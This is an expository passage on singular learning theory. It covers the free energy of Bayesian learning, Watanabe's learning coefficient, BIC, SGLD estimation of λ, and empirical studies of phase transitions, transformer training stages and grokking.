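Muta and Imaizumi also connect λ to a standard measure of complexity, the covering number. For a set of parameter settings and a tolerance τ, this is the smallest number of loss functions needed so that every setting in the set has a loss within τ of one of them on every example. In their second theorem, the set is a small ball of radius δ around a setting w₀ with the lowest possible expected loss. For suitable constants A and C, and for every τ above Cδ², the covering number is at most

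(1 + 2A/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ).

If the expression in brackets is 10, for example, the limit is 10¹⁴ for the solution with 2λ = 14 and 10²¹ for the one with 2λ = 21. A bound based on the number of weights would have an exponent of 26.

The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic and that no function, inside or outside the model class, has a lower expected loss than w₀. It also requires that the gradient varies between examples by no more than a constant times the Hessian allows, which holds for the −ln p loss. From this, Muta and Imaizumi derive that, with high probability, the expected loss near w₀ exceeds the training loss by at most

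96·√(2λAB/n) + C′δ² + η,

where B is the largest possible loss in the ball, C′ is another constant, and the probability rises with n and the margin η.

This guarantee covers ordinary trained networks as well as Bayesian ones, if training ends inside the ball. But if A and B are both 1 and 2λ is 14, getting the first term below 0.1 takes about 13 million examples, and the second term doesn't shrink with more data. The assumption that training ends near w₀ is also strong, because a network that ends there already predicts well. The expected loss is flat to first order at its minimum, so every setting in the ball has an excess loss of order δ² or less.

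The proof first derives a covering bound with the Hessian's rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. The rank bound is therefore always at least as good. For the solution whose spare unit has only zero weights, its exponent would be 12 instead of 14. So the theorem supports the idea that fewer effective parameters mean a smaller gap, but gives no reason to prefer λ to the simpler Hessian rank.

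### Networks that are not analytic

The volume law and the theorems of Muta and Imaizumi assume an analytic loss. Networks with tanh units satisfy this assumption, as do those with GELU, a smooth and now widely used alternative to ReLU. ReLU networks don't, because max(0, ·) has a kink at zero.

A single ReLU unit can make the loss non-analytic. Suppose softness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true function is zero, and the model is max(0, x + b). If b is −1 or less, the unit is off for every papaya and the loss is zero. If b is slightly larger, at −1 + t, the loss is t³/6. An analytic function that is zero on a whole interval must be zero everywhere, and this loss isn't. The volume of near-optimal settings also doesn't shrink to zero, so λ would be 0. In the papaya network, a ReLU unit that is off for every possible papaya leaves all four of its parameters free to vary within some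 range, which makes it even more degenerate than a spare tanh unit.

The theory extends to some ReLU networks. Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions according to which units are on. Within each region the network is linear, so some methods for linear networks apply. A unit that is off in every region, and stays off under small changes to the parameters, can be removed. Kurumadani credits this work with finding the learning coefficient for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

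The evidence is less encouraging for deeper ReLU networks. Muta and Imaizumi built small networks that compute the zero function, with one or five hidden layers, and estimated λ by sampling parameters near each solution. With GELU units, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was roughly at or below 2λ, as their theorem predicts. With ReLU units, the results did not clearly support this prediction. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* dismisses ReLU's lack of analyticity as unimportant, and sampling error could account for some of the discrepancy. But experiments on generalisation often use ReLU networks, so applying the theory to them requires evidence from trained networks as well as proofs for smooth ones.

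## The free energy of a learning model

A region of parameter space with a small learning coefficient has many settings that fit the data almost as well as its best one, but that best setting may fit worse than settings elsewhere. To work out which region holds most of the posterior, we need to measure fit and volume on a common scale. Physicists use such a scale, called free energy, to predict, for example, when ice melts.

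### Energy and the number of arrangements

Suppose a chain-like molecule has one folded arrangement with energy 0 and 1,000 unfolded arrangements with energy 5 each. At temperature T (in units of energy), the Boltzmann distribution gives each arrangement with energy E a probability proportional to e^(−E/T).

The folded arrangement is always more probable than any single unfolded one, but the unfolded arrangements together are 1,000·e^(−5/T) times as probable as the folded one. At T = 0.5 this ratio is 0.045, so the molecule is folded 96% of the time. At T = 1 it is 6.7, so the molecule is unfolded 87% of the time.

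The entropy of a distribution is S = −Σ p ln p, which equals ln N for N equally likely arrangements. If U is the average energy, the free energy is

F = U − TS.

The folded state has a free energy of 0. The unfolded state has an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9, so its free energy is 5 − 6.9T. The state with the lower free energy is more probable, and the two free energies are equal at T = 0.72. Above that temperature, the unfolded state is more probable because its larger number of arrangements outweighs its higher energy.

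For the molecule as a whole, let Z be the sum of e^(−E/T) over all arrangements. Each arrangement has probability p = e^(−E/T)/Z, so −ln p = E/T + ln Z. Averaging both sides gives S = U/T + ln Z, so F = U − TS = −T ln Z. Any other distribution over the arrangements has a higher U − TS. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, derives the same distribution by maximising entropy for a given average energy.

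### The posterior as a Boltzmann distribution

The posterior after n examples is proportional to p(w)·e^(−nL(w)), so it is a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy and 1/n as temperature. When n is small, parameter settings w with quite different losses all remain plausible, just as a hot system can occupy states of different energy. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the settings with the lowest loss.

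The counterpart of Z is the evidence,

Z_n = ∫ p(w)·e^(−nL(w)) dw,

which is the probability that the model gives to all n labels before seeing any of them. Statisticians call F_n = −ln Z_n the free energy of the model. In physical terms it is F/T, since they leave out the factor of 1/n.

| Physics | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Parameter setting w |
| Energy | Training loss L(w) |
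| Temperature T | 1/n |
| Density of states | Prior p(w) |
| Entropy of a group of states | Logarithm of the group's prior volume |
| Partition function Z | Evidence Z_n |
| Free energy divided by temperature, F/T | F_n = −ln Z_n |

The papaya network with 324 settings shows the same competition as the molecule. Suppose the true rule is "orange or soft, but not both", which 2 settings compute, while 31 settings compute "orange or soft". Let each setting give a probability of 0.9 to its own answer, and let the four kinds of papaya be equally common. The true rule then has an average loss of 0.105. The other rule is wrong about a quarter of the papayas, so its loss is 0.655. The free energies of the two groups of settings are

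- 0.655n + ln(324/31) = 0.655n + 2.35 for "orange or soft", and
- 0.105n + ln(324/2) = 0.105n + 5.09 for the true rule.

With four papayas, one of each kind, these come to 4.97 and 5.51, so the wrong rule is still more probable. With eight papayas, two of each kind, they come to 7.59 and 5.93. The right rule becomes more probable at about five papayas.

Physicists have studied learning in this way since the 1980s. The review *Neural Networks* traces the key ideas to papers by Elizabeth Gardner from 1987 and 1988. Levin, Tishby and Solla published *A statistical approach to learning and generalization in layered neural networks* in 1990. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of the physicist John Hopfield, lists that paper among the important work of the period. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby published *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* in 1992, which later work such as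 *Retarded Learning* cites. The lecture notes *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) use the same correspondence between a physical distribution over trained networks and the posterior.

The table above largely follows *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* by LaMont and Wiggins (2017). They credit earlier physicists with the basic correspondence and extend it to quantities such as heat capacity.

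### Free energy as the best compromise

Free energy is also the lowest achievable value of a sum of loss and complexity. Let q be any distribution over parameter settings, and measure its distance from the prior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) when w comes from q. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Then

F_n = min over q of { n·E_q[L] + KL(q‖p) },

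where E_q[L] is the average loss of settings drawn from q.

To prove this, write the logarithm of the posterior as ln p(w) − nL(w) + F_n. Subtracting this from ln q(w) and averaging over q gives

KL(q‖posterior) = KL(q‖p) + n·E_q[L] − F_n.

The left side is never negative and is zero only when q is the posterior, so the posterior is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. The identity holds exactly for any number of examples and any model, singular or not.

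Dividing this expression by n gives U − TS, with −KL(q‖p) as the entropy. The entropy is never positive, because the divergence KL(q‖p), which measures how much the data have narrowed the prior, is never negative. If q is the prior restricted to a region that holds a fraction V of the prior's volume, the divergence is ln(1/V). For the 31 of 324 settings that compute "orange or soft", the divergence is ln(324/31) ≈ 2.35, the value in the papaya example.

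For a large network, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational Bayes, a common approximation, searches for the best q within a simpler family, such as distributions that treat groups of parameters as independent. By the equation above, the value it finds exceeds F_n by the divergence between that q and the posterior. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), Watanabe points out that in singular models this excess can grow with ln n, so the approximation can overestimate the complexity penalty however much data there is.

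### Where λ log n comes from

With continuous parameters, the posterior can keep narrowing as n grows, so the cost in volume grows too. The volume law for near-optimal settings shows how fast. For now, ignore the difference between training loss and expected loss, and let L₀ be the lowest loss. Take q to be the prior restricted to settings with a loss of at most L₀ + ε. These settings have volume V(ε) ≈ cε^λ (when the multiplicity m is 1), so the sum of loss and divergence is at most

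nL₀ + nε − λ ln ε − ln c.

A larger ε allows more loss but costs less volume. Setting the derivative n − λ/ε to zero gives

ε = λ/n.

Putting this value back into the sum gives nL₀ + λ ln n + (λ − λ ln λ − ln c). The expression in brackets doesn't depend on n, so to leading orders

F_n ≈ nL₀ + λ ln n.

Replacing this sharp cut-off with the true posterior changes only the constant, which becomes −ln(c·Γ(λ+1)). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

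For example, a model might have one parameter w between −1 and 1, a uniform prior, n = 10,000, and a loss of either w² or w⁴. With w², λ is 1/2, so the best ε is 0.00005 and w must lie within 0.007 of zero. With w⁴, λ is 1/4, and w can be anywhere within 0.07 of zero.

| Loss | nε | Cost in volume, −ln V(ε) | Total | λ ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.50 | 4.95 | 5.45 | 4.61 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.30 |

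Both losses have a minimum of zero, but the flatter one has the lower free energy. Nearly all of the free energy comes from the volume term.

### Watanabe's formula

The derivation leaves out the randomness of the sample. Watanabe's theorem includes it. Let w₀ be a setting with the lowest expected loss on new data. As Watanabe (2012) states in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*,

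F_n = nL(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + R_n,

where R_n is a random term that settles into a fixed distribution as n grows.

The ln ln n term comes from the logarithm in the volume law, which appears when m is above 1. It can matter in practice because ln n is not very large. For the single tanh unit with a true function of zero, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. At n = 10,000, λ ln n is 4.6 and ln ln n is 2.2, so the ln ln n term removes almost half the penalty.

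In the first term, L(w₀) is the training loss of the parameter setting that does best on new data, which usually isn't the one that fits the training data best. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, nL(w₀) exceeds the lowest total training loss by d/2 on average. Watanabe notes that the difference is much larger in singular models, so using the lowest training loss in place of L(w₀) can be badly misleading.

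The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, the parameters to lie in a bounded region that includes its edges, and the log-probabilities to be analytic functions of the parameters. ReLU networks fail this last condition. The prior must also be smooth and may vanish only in a sufficiently regular way.

Another condition limits how much the difference in loss varies from example to example. Let f be the loss of w minus the loss of w₀ on a single example. The average of f must be at least some positive constant times the average of f², so a setting whose expected loss is close to the best must also have a loss close to that of w₀ on individual examples. This condition holds if the model contains the true distribution, or if the true distribution is regular for the model. It can fail when the model is both wrong and singular.

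To see why the condition matters, suppose half of all papayas are tasty, colour and softness are unrelated to taste, and the model must give every papaya the same probability of being tasty, either 0.9 or 0.1. The two options have the same expected loss. But among 10,000 papayas, the number of tasty ones typically differs from the number of others by about 100, so the total losses of the two options differ by about 100 × ln 9, or 220. This difference is due to chance, and it is larger than a complexity term of, say, 10 ln n = 92.

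### The Bayesian information criterion

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to

BIC = nL(ŵ) + (d/2) ln n,

where ŵ is the setting with the lowest training loss. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and which statisticians widely use to choose between models. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the penalty geometrically. The posterior occupies a ball with a radius of order n^(−1/2) around the best setting. In d dimensions this ball has a volume of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) ln n. Each parameter therefore costs half of ln n.

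This penalty is implausibly large for overparameterised networks. The smallest network in the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10 had 1.2 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 images, so its penalty would be about 6.5 million. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a total loss of 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000. By this criterion, a network that classified every training image correctly and with full confidence would score far worse than guessing.

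The Bayesian information criterion fails for neural networks partly because they are singular and partly because it assumes enough data to determine every parameter. Replacing d/2 with λ corrects only the first problem. When λ is not small compared with n, the constant −ln(c·Γ(λ+1)) may still be large, so nL + λ ln n can be a poor approximation to the free energy.

### Loss on the next example

The free energy also determines how well the model predicts new data. The probability of the first n + 1 labels, Z_{n+1}, is the probability of the first n labels times the probability the model gives the next label after learning from them. The loss on the next example is therefore F_{n+1} − F_n, and the free energy is the total loss from predicting the examples one at a time, updating the posterior after each.

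If ℓ₀ is the lowest expected loss of any setting, then the average of F_n over samples is about nℓ₀ + λ ln n. The expected loss on the next example is the amount by which this grows,

ℓ₀ + λ ln((n + 1)/n) ≈ ℓ₀ + λ/n.

If the model contains the true distribution, ℓ₀ is the loss that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities, so λ/n is all of the extra loss from having to learn them. In the network with 100 spare tanh units, λ was 5. With 10,000 examples, its extra loss would be 0.0005 per prediction, compared with 0.01 for a regular model that also has 200 parameters.

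Subtracting two approximations in this way does not prove the λ/n law, because the error in F_n could change by as much as λ/n from one example to the next. Watanabe proves the law separately, under the same conditions as the free energy formula.

The law describes an average over datasets, so the loss for a single dataset can be higher or lower. Watanabe shows that the excess loss on new data and the excess loss in leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others, add up to about 2λ/n. When the excess loss in cross-validation is unusually low, the excess loss on new data is therefore likely to be unusually high.

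The generalisation gap depends on the singular fluctuation ν, which measures how much the probabilities given to individual examples vary across the posterior. The expected training loss of the Bayesian prediction is ℓ₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n, so the gap in loss is 2ν/n. In a regular model that contains the truth, ν and λ both equal d/2, but in singular models they can differ, so a small λ doesn't by itself mean a small gap.

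All these results concern predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas ordinary training returns a single parameter setting. For the setting with the highest likelihood, the excess loss on new data depends on the largest random fluctuation among the optimal settings. Watanabe gives this as a reason why Bayesian prediction does better than maximum likelihood in singular models. A trained network could therefore be in a region with a small λ and still have an excess loss greater than λ/n.

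### λ as a heat capacity

In physics, heat capacity is the energy a system absorbs per degree of warming. Suppose a weight on a spring has potential energy w². By the equipartition theorem, this energy averages T/2 at temperature T, so it contributes 1/2 to the heat capacity. If the potential energy is w⁴ instead, the average is T/4 and the contribution is 1/4. These contributions equal the learning coefficients of the losses w² and w⁴.

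The same relation holds for more complicated losses. Suppose we weight each setting by e^(−βnL(w)) instead of e^(−nL(w)), where β is an inverse temperature that we can vary without changing the data. For β of order 1/ln n, Watanabe proves that the average of nL(w) is nL(w₀) + λ/β, plus smaller terms. We can therefore estimate λ by measuring the average total loss at two temperatures and dividing the difference by the change in 1/β, much as one measures a heat capacity.

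When the total training loss is averaged over a posterior with the likelihood raised to the power β = 1/ln n, the result is approximately nL(w₀) + λ ln n, which matches the leading terms of the free energy. Watanabe calls this average the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion. Estimating it requires sampling from the modified posterior, but not knowing λ or the true distribution.

LaMont and Wiggins define a *learning capacity* in a similar way, as the rate at which the predictive loss rises with 1/n. In the limit of large samples, the learning capacity equals λ (their learning coefficient is 2λ). With smaller samples it can be lower, because some parameters do not yet respond to the data.

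LaMont and Wiggins give the example of a normal distribution with an unknown mean in K dimensions and a normal prior. If the noise in one measurement is ten times as large as the spread of the prior, the learning capacity after n = 10 measurements is under 1% of its final value of K/2, because the prior still determines the mean. It reaches 25% at n = 100 and 83% at n = 1,000. They compare this to physical systems in which some kinds of motion stop contributing to the heat capacity at high temperature.

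Their second example is a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates. The model's three free parameters are the two rates and the share of one species. They calculated a learning capacity of 1.5 from 100 simulated lifetimes when both species were equally common. When one was absent, the capacity was 0.61, close to the 0.5 of a model with one parameter. The rate of the missing species has no effect on the data, much like the incoming weights of a switched-off hidden unit.

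### Choosing between two regions

Suppose a network's parameter space has two regions that fit the data well. In region A, the lowest loss is 0.30 and the local learning coefficient is 10. Region B has a lower loss, 0.29, but its local learning coefficient is 50. If the free energy formula holds within each region, then

F_A = 0.30n + 10 ln n and F_B = 0.29n + 50 ln n.

The posterior probability of B divided by that of A is e^(F_A − F_B). The table also gives the expected loss on new data if the posterior were confined to one region.

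| Examples n | F_A | F_B | Loss on new data, A | Loss on new data, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 635 | 0.310 | 0.340 |
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,361 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| 42,600 | 12,887 | 12,887 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| 100,000 | 30,115 | 29,576 | 0.300 | 0.291 |

At n = 10,000, A's free energy is lower by 268, so A is about 10¹¹⁷ times as probable as B. At n = 100,000, B's is lower by 539, and nearly all of the posterior is in B. The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 ln n, at about 42,600 examples. The advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while the extra penalty for complexity grows only as ln n, so the region with the lower loss always ends up with nearly all of the posterior once n is large enough.

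The last two columns show that even an ideal Bayesian learner's posterior doesn't always favour the region that predicts best. B would predict better than A from 4,000 examples onwards, yet the posterior stays in A, the simpler region, until 42,600 because free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far. A posterior confined to B would have predicted the first few thousand examples much worse than one confined to A, and it would need many more examples to make up the difference. Watanabe likewise notes that the model with the lowest free energy can differ from the one with the lowest loss on new data.

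### In what sense this is a phase transition

Ice has less energy and less entropy than liquid water, and water freezes because entropy matters less as the temperature falls. Adding training examples lowers the temperature 1/n, and at 42,600 examples the posterior moves from the higher-entropy region A to the lower-energy region B. As in freezing, the free energy changes continuously, but its slope changes abruptly. That slope is the expected loss on the next example, which drops from 0.300 to 0.291. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and the drop in loss corresponds to the latent heat water releases when it freezes.

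The switch to B is fast but not instantaneous. Near the switch, each additional example multiplies the odds of B by about 1.009, so the probability of B rises from 1% to 99% over roughly 1,000 examples, or about 2% of the examples seen by then. If both learning coefficients were 100 times as large, the switch would come at about 6.3 million examples but would still take only about 1,000, a much smaller share of the total. The effective number of parameters therefore acts like the number of particles in a physical system, where a transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

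Watanabe mentions that singular models have phase transitions as the sample grows. A regular model with a single optimum has no second region for the posterior to move to. Even if it had several optima, λ would be d/2 at each, so the λ ln n terms would cancel and the regions' free energies would differ only through the loss and the constants.

These transitions happen as n increases, with a new posterior for each n. Levine also uses the term for sudden changes in the estimated local learning coefficient while a network trains on a fixed dataset. The formula for F_n doesn't predict when these changes occur, because training time isn't one of its variables.

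### Where the analogy breaks down

For a given dataset, the posterior matches a Boltzmann distribution exactly. Differences from an ordinary physical system appear when the data, the prior or the training method changes.

The energy L(w) is an average over the sample, so every new example changes it slightly, whereas cooling a piece of metal doesn't change the forces between its atoms. LaMont and Wiggins compare the data to quenched disorder, such as impurities frozen at random places in a solid. Randomness in the data can shift a transition considerably. If the difference in loss between A and B on single examples has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total difference over 42,600 examples typically varies by about 100 between samples, enough to move the switch by roughly 11,000 examples in either direction.

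An ordinary posterior also ties temperature to the amount of data, and β can be varied only by abandoning Bayes' rule. Using 1/n as the temperature is partly a convention. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) instead uses d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Its entropy is an average per parameter, so multiplying it by d/n gives the same result as multiplying the total entropy by 1/n.

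Zhang, Saxe and colleagues compare minima by the curvature of the loss, with an entropy per parameter of −(1/2d) Σ ln hᵢ, where d is the number of parameters and the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A wide minimum can therefore have a lower free energy than a deeper, narrower one when data are scarce. They acknowledge that their formula breaks down when an eigenvalue is zero, a case the learning coefficient handles.

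But curvature can still matter when λ is the same. If one minimum has twice the curvature of another in 1,000 directions, its free energy is higher by 500 ln 2, or about 347. This difference stays constant as n grows, so it belongs to the remainder in Watanabe's formula. In the example of regions A and B, the whole difference in complexity at the switch is only 426. For large networks, comparing regions by λ alone can therefore give the wrong answer at realistic sample sizes.

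The entropy depends on the prior, which someone has to choose, whereas one can measure the density of states in a physical system. Making a uniform prior ten times as wide in each of d directions adds d ln 10 to the free energy without changing λ or the fit. LaMont and Wiggins simulated data from five simple models and then compared the models using very broad priors. The only model without free parameters received a probability of one, whichever model had produced the data. To avoid this, they propose a prior that gives every distinguishable distribution about the same weight at the given sample size.

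Some priors change λ as well. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for expressing ignorance, is zero at the singularities of a model, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2. Singular models therefore lose their advantage in the formula, even though the architecture and the loss are the same. Watanabe also describes mixture models in which changing one constant in the prior causes a phase transition between regions with different learning coefficients.

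The Boltzmann distribution describes a system in equilibrium, one that has had time to explore its states. A system can also stay out of equilibrium, as very pure water does when it remains liquid well below its freezing point. Training could likewise remain in region A long after B has the lower free energy, or reach B early because the starting weights were nearby. Levine stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to SGD, so experiments must test whether trained networks follow the formula.

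## Whether trained networks follow the free energy formula

To compare a trained network with the free energy formula, we need its loss and its local learning coefficient λ. The loss is easy to compute. Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few kinds of model, and researchers estimate λ for other networks by sampling.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

The standard method, from Lau and colleagues, uses the link between λ and heat capacity. Suppose we sample parameter settings near a trained solution w\* with probability proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), where β = 1/ln n. Their average loss exceeds the loss at w\* by about λ/(nβ), which suggests the estimate

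λ̂ = (n/ln n) · (average sampled loss − L(w\*)).

With 10,000 examples, for instance, n/ln n is 1,086. If the loss is w², the samples have an average loss of 0.00046, so λ̂ is 0.5.

The samples have to stay near w\*, or the estimate would describe other solutions too. Lau and colleagues therefore add a spring of strength γ, which multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−(γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). The sampler, known as stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, works as follows:

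1. Start at w\*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples.
3. Change each parameter by −(ε/2)·nβ times its gradient, plus (ε/2)·γ times its distance back to w\*, plus a random number with variance ε.
4. Record the loss on the batch and go back to step 2.
5. After thousands of steps, discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract L(w\*) and multiply by n/ln n.

Each step costs about as much as a step of SGD, so the method works on large networks.

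### Checks against known answers

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's theorem gives exact values. They generated more than 500 random networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and lowered the rank of roughly half the weight matrices. The estimates followed the exact values closely at every size, even when sampling started from a solution that SGD had found instead of the true parameters.

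These tests were favourable in some ways. The data came from a network of the same architecture, so the model could represent the true function exactly. Lau and colleagues also tuned the sampler separately for each network size. The largest networks needed a step size 25 times smaller than the smallest ones did, and five times as many steps. Some runs diverged despite this tuning.

Aoyagi's theorem gives the smallest local value of λ in a network, whereas the sampler measures λ at one solution. Lau and colleagues expect the two values to differ little in linear networks, but aren't certain. The values differ at some solutions of the 26-weight network that Muta and Imaizumi analysed. Replacing a hard boundary around w\* with a spring is also only conjectured to leave λ unchanged.

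### What the estimates depend on

The estimate is too low when the sampler's steps are too small for it to spread out fully, and it is too high or grows without limit when the steps are too large. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that the estimate for one trained network was 116.7 ± 2.2 with calibrated settings and 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from a network with a different activation function.

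For a single switched-off unit in the same network, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. Negative estimates can occur when w\* is not a minimum, or when the sampler moves to a region of lower loss. A stronger spring prevents this movement but can hide the shape of the loss. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* adds that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges, and that convergence is hard to judge when the true value is unknown.

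The length of the run also affects what the sampler measures. A direction in which the loss rises as ½Sw² should contribute 1/2 to λ, whatever its curvature S. After t steps, an ideal sampler gives it a contribution of

½ · nβS/(nβS + γ) · (1 − e^(−εt(nβS + γ))).

Lau and colleagues' experiments with image networks used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and 3,000 steps in most cases. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the contributions would be:

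| Curvature S | Contribution to the estimate | True contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With these settings, the estimate mainly counts the directions with high curvature.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with different step sizes, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to higher test accuracy and lower estimates of λ, even among networks whose training loss had reached zero. Nobody knows the true λ of a ResNet18, so the researchers kept the sampler settings fixed and compared only relative values.

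As with sharpness, the correlation doesn't show that a lower λ causes higher accuracy. The sampler is sensitive to curvature, so the lower estimates could also partly reflect flatter minima instead of greater degeneracy.

### A switch the posterior makes and SGD does not

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will jump from a simple solution to a more accurate, complex one as the number of examples grows. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a network small enough for them to calculate λ by hand. The network squeezes six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the inputs:

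f(x) = max(0, WᵀWx + b).

W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six constants, so the model has 18 parameters. Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. In every example, only one input is non-zero.

In one solution, the tips of the six arrows form a regular hexagon. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the function, which leaves 17 effective parameters and a λ of 8.5. In another solution, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The sixth arrow and its constant can then vary within some range without any effect, which removes three more effective parameters and gives a λ of 7. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and the hexagon 0.0482.

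Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for a range of sample sizes, with ten datasets at each, and sorted the samples by the shape their arrows formed. The posterior switched from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula had predicted a switch at about 600.

At this sample size, the formula gives the right order of magnitude for the switch, but the exact location also depends on the constant terms. If we use the losses as they stand, the leading terms balance when 0.0206n = 1.5 ln n, at about 445 examples. If we halve the losses, as Chen and colleagues' probability model seems to require, they balance at about 1,010. A difference of about 3 in the constant terms would move either figure to 600.

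The researchers then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting close to arrangements with four corners so that training would pass through solutions with high loss. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each plateau matched an arrangement they had already identified. The estimated λ rose at each drop, so lower loss came with higher complexity, as in the posterior.

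However, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior prefers the hexagon at 1,000 examples. Some runs instead moved to a variant of the pentagon with a positive constant for the sixth input. This variant has the same λ as the hexagon (8.5) but a higher loss (0.0618), so to leading order the formula doesn't favour it over the hexagon at any sample size. Chen and colleagues suggest that SGD may be able to reach the hexagon, but with low probability at each step.

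"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a weaker connection between SGD and the Bayesian posterior, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It says that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The paper's analysis supports this for most of the observed moves and is inconclusive for two. The hypothesis doesn't predict when SGD will move, and it allows SGD to miss moves that the posterior makes. Most of the observed moves were between four-cornered arrangements, where the loss is not analytic, so Watanabe's theorem does not directly apply.

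### Stages in small transformers

In larger networks, nobody can list the solutions in advance. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) instead estimated λ repeatedly during training and looked for changes in what the network had learned. They studied a language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that solves regression problems. Each problem has its own hidden linear rule. The network sees a series of inputs with their outputs and has to predict the output for the next input. To do this well, it must work out the rule from the examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

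Hoogland and colleagues marked a boundary wherever the curve of estimates levelled off. The stages between these boundaries roughly matched changes in the networks:

| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one. |
| | 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common short sequences. |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token. |
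| | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the text. |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples. |
| | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples. |
| | 40,000–320,000 | It became worse at in-context learning on unusually large inputs, and many weights shrank to zero. |

The last row combines two stages. Both networks also had a final stage in which the researchers found no significant change. Training from other random starting points produced similar stages. In the regression network, Hessian-based statistics showed less clear boundaries between stages.

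These estimates are not strictly local learning coefficients. A network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum, so Hoogland and colleagues needed a strong spring to get stable values. They also sampled at a high temperature. For the language model, the multiplier nβ was only 100/ln 100, or 21.7, so an estimate of 20 would mean that sampling had raised the average loss by 0.92, whereas λ is defined by rises in loss close to zero. The curves show that the networks' sensitivity to fairly large parameter changes shifts as they learn, but they are weaker evidence about degeneracy itself.

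The estimated λ fell during some stages of training, between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and after step 40,000 in the regression network. In the regression network, part of the fall may come from the weights that shrank to zero, because the output then no longer depends on many other parameters. The polygon experiments showed only increases, and Hoogland and colleagues say that no existing theory of training accounts for the decreases. The free energy falls if λ decreases while the loss stays the same, but this doesn't explain why a network would first reach the more complex solution.

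The regression network learned a transient solution, meaning one that appears during training and is later replaced. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned a method that handled unusually large inputs, and it then lost part of this ability while still improving on typical ones. A changing balance between loss and complexity could explain such a replacement if the later solution had a lower loss but a higher λ, like the hexagon. Here, both the loss and the estimated λ fell, so if the estimates are right, the later solution has the lower free energy at any sample size, to leading order. The earlier solution must then have come first for some other reason, such as being easier for SGD to reach.

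### Grokking as a choice between basins

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts badly on new data until, much later, its test accuracy suddenly rises. Researchers often study it with modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. With 97 numbers, for example, 50 + 60 = 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible sums, and it can either memorise those or learn a method that works for all 9,409.

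*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) explains grokking as a move between two regions of low training loss. The network first enters a region with a high λ, where it memorises, and later moves to one with a lower λ, where it generalises. The posterior favours the second region because of its lower λ.

To calculate λ, they used networks with one hidden layer of K units, each of which squares its weighted sum. For addition with p numbers, each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Rescaling removes one of these from the count, as in the networks that Graziani studied, so each unit has 3p − 1 effective parameters. For a typical solution in which every unit does something different, and if K is not too large,

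λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

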